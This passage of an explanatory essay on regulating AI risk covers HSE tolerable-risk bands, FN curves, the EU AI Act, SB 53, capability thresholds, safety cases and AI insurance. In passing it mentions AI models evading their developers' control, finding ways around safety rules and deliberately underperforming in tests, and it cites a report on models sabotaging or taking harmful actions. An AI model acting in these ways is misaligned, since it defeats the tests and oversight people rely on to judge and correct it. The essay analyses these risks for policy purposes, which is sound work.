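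But the result depends on which models the government includes. Suppose it adds a fourth, in which a limited release drives users to a less careful competitor, so the chance of catastrophe is 12% after a limited release and 1% after an unrestricted one. In that model, the limited release has an expected loss of $108 billion and the unrestricted one an expected gain of $10 billion. The limited release's largest regret rises to $118 billion, and the robust choice becomes the unrestricted release. The government therefore has to judge whether the fourth model is believable enough to include, which is the kind of judgment about probability it was trying to avoid.

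## Deciding what risk is acceptable

Comparing two policies can show which is better, but a regulator may also have to decide whether a risk is low enough to allow. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has published numerical guidelines for risks of death. They began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power, and said they should be based on public opinion.

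HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three bands:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | HSE's judgment |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | unacceptable in all but exceptional cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | broadly acceptable |

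The upper limits rarely decide whether a risk is acceptable, because the risks in most industries are far below them. In 1999–2000, about one British construction worker in 21,000 died at work. The public's yearly risk of death from gas-related fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning was about 1 in 1.5 million.

HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, so a low average can't hide a highly exposed group, as it could in the earlier face-recognition example.

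### As low as reasonably practicable

In the middle band, British employers must keep reducing a risk until further measures are no longer "reasonably practicable". The main precedent is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that owners can leave out a safety measure only if they can show that the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

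Suppose 1,000 workers each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying every year, and a machine guard would halve that risk. The guard would prevent 0.05 deaths a year. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the guard would be worth £50,000 a year. If it cost £80,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under the *Edwards* test the employer would probably still have to install it, because a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the guard cost £5 million a year, or 100 times the benefit, the employer could almost certainly refuse.

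HSE has no formula for separating these cases, but thinks employers should accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is greater. It does not consider whether a particular company can afford the measure.

HSE's system is a compromise between three ways of setting standards, each of which HSE considers inadequate alone. A fixed limit protects everyone equally but may lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits puts no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, and would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

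### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk does not limit the total number of deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. On average, a thousand such cars would cause one death a century, and 10 million would cause 100 a year.

Regulators therefore also limit how often large accidents may happen, using *FN curves*. N is a number of deaths, and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The limit usually has the form

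F ≤ C / N^α

C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person. The slope, α, sets how much rarer accidents must be as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 100 times rarer if the slope is 1, and 10,000 times rarer if it is 2.

HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the cluster of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk barely tolerable after improvements. The table extends the limit to larger accidents using each slope.

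| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, slope 1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 500,000 or more | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 billion |

The argument for a steeper slope is that people mind one accident that kills 1,000 more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The Netherlands uses a slope of 2 for industrial sites and allows accidents with at least one death at most once in 1,000 years. For accidents with at least 50 deaths, its limit is once in 2.5 million years, 500 times stricter than HSE's. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* notes that regulators' limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and questions the merits of the Dutch one.

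FN limits can also give inconsistent results, because they check each size of accident separately. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 100 people once in 8,000 years fails the slope-1 limit, which is once in 10,000 years for 100 deaths. Its expected toll is 0.0125 deaths a year. A second plant could have accidents that kill ten people (9 times in 10,000 years), 100 people (9 times in 100,000 years) or 1,000 people (once in 100,000 years). It passes at every point on the curve, although its expected toll is 0.028 deaths a year, more than twice as high.

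HSE warns that its figure for 50 deaths may not be valid for very different kinds of risk, and applying it to human extinction shows why. Extending the slope-1 limit to 8 billion deaths gives a maximum frequency of 1 in 800 billion a year. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 40 million times the limit. No test or model could show that the risk was within the limit, because the chance of an error in the argument would be far higher than 1 in 800 billion.

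The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year is within HSE's tolerable band for an individual member of the public. AI would therefore be tolerable as a risk to each person if developers had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it, but far from tolerable as a risk to everyone at once. The AI experts' estimate of 3%, or about 1 in 2,600 a year, is above the tolerable band even for an individual.

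### Fixed guarantees

Some safety rules don't use probabilities. Britain bans the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because workers' exposure to it is so hard to control. Nuclear designers must show that a reactor would survive a set list of accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe combined with the failure of a safety system. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed combine such rules with probability estimates.

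Banks rely more on probabilities. A bank might calculate that it will lose no more than $1 million on 95% of days, but this leaves out how much it could lose on the other 5%. Regulators therefore also test whether it would survive a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, certifies submarines on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as hull tests. It doesn't accept probability estimates as proof because nobody can verify them.

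The finding is less convincing for cybersecurity, because the fixed element there is mainly a severity score for software flaws, which doesn't guarantee anything. The score rates how severe a flaw is, regardless of how likely attackers are to use it.

Touzet and colleagues describe several obstacles to fixed guarantees for AI. It is hard to list every possible accident in advance, a model may find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can directly test a catastrophic loss of control. At present it is easier to set fixed rules for developers than for models. For example, a company can promise not to release a model that passes a certain test, even if it can't guarantee how the model will behave.

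### What AI law requires

The EU AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Once these duties take effect, providers will have to identify foreseeable risks, test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. These duties suit established harms, because a company can measure how often its software wrongly rejects qualified applicants, but the Act does not specify an acceptable rate.

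The EU AI Act places other duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models so capable and widely used that they could do large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is a poor guide to risk, but it is easy to measure early. According to a Commission statement quoted by ASIS International, providers of these models must "assess and mitigate" the risks.

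California's SB 53 is more specific about the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

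| Rule | Harm covered | Limit on probability |
|---|---|---|
| HSE guideline for industrial sites | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | provider chooses thresholds |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | large-scale harm from the most capable models | none |
| California's SB 53 | over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | none |

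SB 53 and HSE both use a figure of about 50 people, but only HSE specifies what frequency is too high. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", which excludes most established harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, or a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal $2 billion in total, SB 53 would not count either as a catastrophe.

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models, but they may also show this in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on the same site, commits companies to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though they can express these estimates in words such as "moderate". They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may proceed only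 if it is.

For the main risks, companies have to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also have to leave a safety margin. For example, if a model becomes unacceptable when it can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and tests typically underestimate its score by 10 percentage points, the company might act when the model scores 65%. The other five points would allow for improvements after the test.

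The companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they set this standard in advance, so that they can't relax it just before a release. But they can still revise it between releases. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the Code, companies must give the EU's AI Office access to any update within five business days of confirming it, so the regulator would at least know about such a change.

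### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release. Developers can test a model's abilities before release, but the probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well others would defend against it.

A government can base an ability threshold for AI models on a probability limit. Suppose it wants the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people to stay below 0.5%. In the 2025 forecasting study, the experts' median estimate of that chance was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% with strong safeguards. The government could require those safeguards for any model with that ability. Developers would then only have to test for the ability, not estimate the chance of an epidemic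 before each release.

After a meeting of experts on this subject, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended quantifying the expected harm from AI capabilities where possible, and using systematic qualitative methods elsewhere. But AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk.

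Without an estimate of the risk, it is hard to know whether a threshold is too high or too low. Risk changes with exposure, even when capability stays the same. A model that can write attack code is less dangerous when only 100 vetted researchers can use it than when anyone can download it for free. The risks from many models also add up, even if the risk from each one looks acceptable.

A developer doesn't have to withhold a model that reaches a risk threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. The company released the model but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Whether that was safe enough depends on how well the restrictions work, which testing the model's abilities doesn't measure.

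### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators already require them for some hazardous industries, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can reject one if the design doesn't reduce risks enough. For an AI model, a developer might argue that the model can't give useful help with a biological weapon. If it can, the developer would have to argue that filters block dangerous requests, that staff would notice repeated attempts to bypass the filters, and that thieves couldn't copy the model and run it without the filters.

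Unlike a threshold, this approach lets reviewers see what the conclusion depends on and challenge each part. The EU's Code similarly requires companies to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. METR (2025) has published a template in which developers compare their risk assessment with predefined tiers and evaluate their safeguards before deciding whether to proceed.

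A safety case needs very strong evidence for each claim it depends on. If there are 20 independent claims and reviewers are 99% confident in each, the chance that all 20 are true is only about 82% (0.99²⁰). Several claims may also depend on the same assumption. For example, if a model deliberately performs badly in tests, every claim based on those tests could be wrong.

The developer usually writes the safety case, which makes it easy to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks whoever writes it should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues say a safety case isn't meant to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, so it can't replace a risk model. It can, however, include a risk model's results.

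Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage concluded that the risk of its models taking harmful actions that led to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Readers can check the report's reasoning, but they can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so what they will cover shows which risks they think they can price. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies $5 million of cover each against AI errors, and each company has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in a year. The expected claims are $50 million. If the errors are independent, a very bad year, three standard deviations above the average, would cost only about $97 million.

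If all the companies use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, claims are $5 billion in one year out of 100 and zero in the other 99. Expected claims are still $50 million a year, but the insurer now needs nearly $5 billion in reserve instead of about $47 million. If investors want 8% a year on that money, the premium for each company rises from about $54,000 to $446,000, and many would not pay it.

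Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a report from the Wall Street Journal, describes a shortage of insurance for the largest AI companies. The reinsurer Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Insurers who specialise in AI estimate that the largest companies' potential liabilities are in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some people in the industry want the US government to pay for losses above a certain level.

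Many other businesses have cover for AI losses that insurers haven't priced. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects that exclusions would cause more disputes over what is covered, and plans to recommend that clients avoid insurers that impose them.

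Insurers sometimes refuse coverage because they have too little data, so a refusal doesn't show that a disaster is likely. Eling warned against using his incident counts to estimate losses. A $50 million policy shows that an outsider has examined the product, often by running simulated tests, and is willing to risk money on the result. It doesn't show that losses above that amount are unlikely, because the insurer doesn't have to pay them.

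### Underwriting imagined disasters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose having underwriters estimate the losses from AI disasters that haven't happened. They base this on the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified the amount of explosive, the time of day and the direction of the wind.

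For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write a detailed disaster scenario and that a separate group of underwriters, working independently, estimate its yearly probability and cost. Each scenario would also describe what could have prevented the disaster. The organisers would combine the underwriters' estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission another scenario. In one of the proposal's examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers to it on the New York subway.

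Underwriters would multiply each kind of failure's yearly rate by its average loss, then add the results. Suppose that AI failures costing $200 million have happened once every ten years, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. Suppose the underwriters also estimate a 1-in-500 chance each year that a faulty update disables hospital software across the country, at a cost of $20 billion. That adds $40 million a year, so an estimate based only on past events would miss two-thirds of the $60 million total.

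Carpenter and colleagues think the process would also reduce excessive fear, because a vague danger is harder to dismiss than a story with an implausible step. But detail can also mislead. A bomb on one Atlanta street corner may be easier to imagine than a bomb in some American city, but it is far less likely. If there are 10,000 similar stories, each with a 1-in-10-million chance, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 1 in 1,000. Underwriters have to estimate the probability of the whole group without counting overlapping stories twice.

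The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent, because it involved estimating losses but not probabilities. Engineers can estimate how far caesium would spread from a given explosion, but it is much harder to estimate how often someone will set off such a bomb. For AI, underwriters have no better record to use than the forecasters did. The proposal may therefore work best as a way to find scenarios and estimate their costs.

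### Who has to prove what

Under the *Edwards* test, a company that creates a known danger has to show that a safeguard isn't worth its cost before rejecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want the people who would restrict AI to justify the restriction. These positions are closer than they seem, because HSE doesn't expect companies to consider hazards that aren't reasonably foreseeable. Much of the dispute is about whether an AI catastrophe is foreseeable enough to put the burden of proof on developers.

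Supporters of *evidence-based AI policy* want to base regulation on demonstrated harms and tested remedies. They worry that governments will otherwise adopt rules that are expensive, ineffective and hard to repeal. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for delay, as it did for tobacco and fossil fuels. The companies that regulation would affect hold much of the evidence about AI. The paper therefore recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document risks and give outsiders access.

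HSE's approach is between these positions. It doesn't treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, but accepts that finding no harm after a thorough search may be some evidence of safety. For an AI system, the absence of failures is some evidence of safety if the company ran thousands of realistic tests, but not if it ran none. When HSE can't estimate a risk, it bases decisions on credible scenarios and is more cautious if the harm would be irreversible.

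Governments sometimes regulate an activity even when its measured rate of harm is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the record showed a low risk of death. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) attributes this to the very high standard of care that people expect for children. The case also shows that a single shocking event can affect policy more than a calculation does.

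### Measures that pay off at any probability

Governments can avoid part of this dispute by choosing measures that are worth their cost even if no catastrophe ever happens. Suppose better backup systems for hospitals cost $20 million a year and prevent $25 million a year in losses from ordinary cyberattacks. These systems are worth buying no matter how likely it is that an AI-enabled attack will shut down hospitals nationwide.

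A more expensive measure may depend on that chance. Suppose it costs $200 million a year, prevents the same $25 million in ordinary losses, and would also halve the probability p of a $100 billion catastrophe. It breaks even when

0.5 × p × $100 billion = $175 million, so p = 0.35% a year

If two people go by expected loss, the one who thinks the yearly chance is 1% should support the measure, and the one who thinks it is 0.01% should oppose it. A break-even figure doesn't settle their disagreement, but it means they only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below 0.35%.

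Evidence can also be worth paying for when people disagree. Suppose a government thinks a measure is equally likely to produce a net gain of $300 million or a net loss of $200 million. Adopting it now has an expected gain of $50 million. If a study could first show which outcome would occur, the government would adopt the measure only if it would produce a gain, which raises the expected gain to $150 million. The study would be worth up to $100 million, provided it was reliable and no disaster happened in the meantime.

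Measures worth taking regardless of a catastrophe's probability are a good place to start, but they may not be enough. Hospital backups, for example, do little about a pandemic or a loss of control over AI. If only an expensive measure with no everyday benefits can reduce a serious danger, governments still have to judge how likely that danger is.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

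One objection to discussing catastrophes is that it makes people care less about the harms AI is causing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how worried they were about different risks.

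Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI risks, at least when they have just read a few headlines. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

A short experiment on people's worries is weaker evidence about what governments and companies do. A person can worry about two risks at once, but a regulator has to divide its inspectors between checking hiring software and checking biological safeguards. The experiment would also miss any effects of years of news coverage. Researchers would have to follow budgets, staff and legislation to find out whether attention to catastrophic scenarios takes resources from work on established harms.
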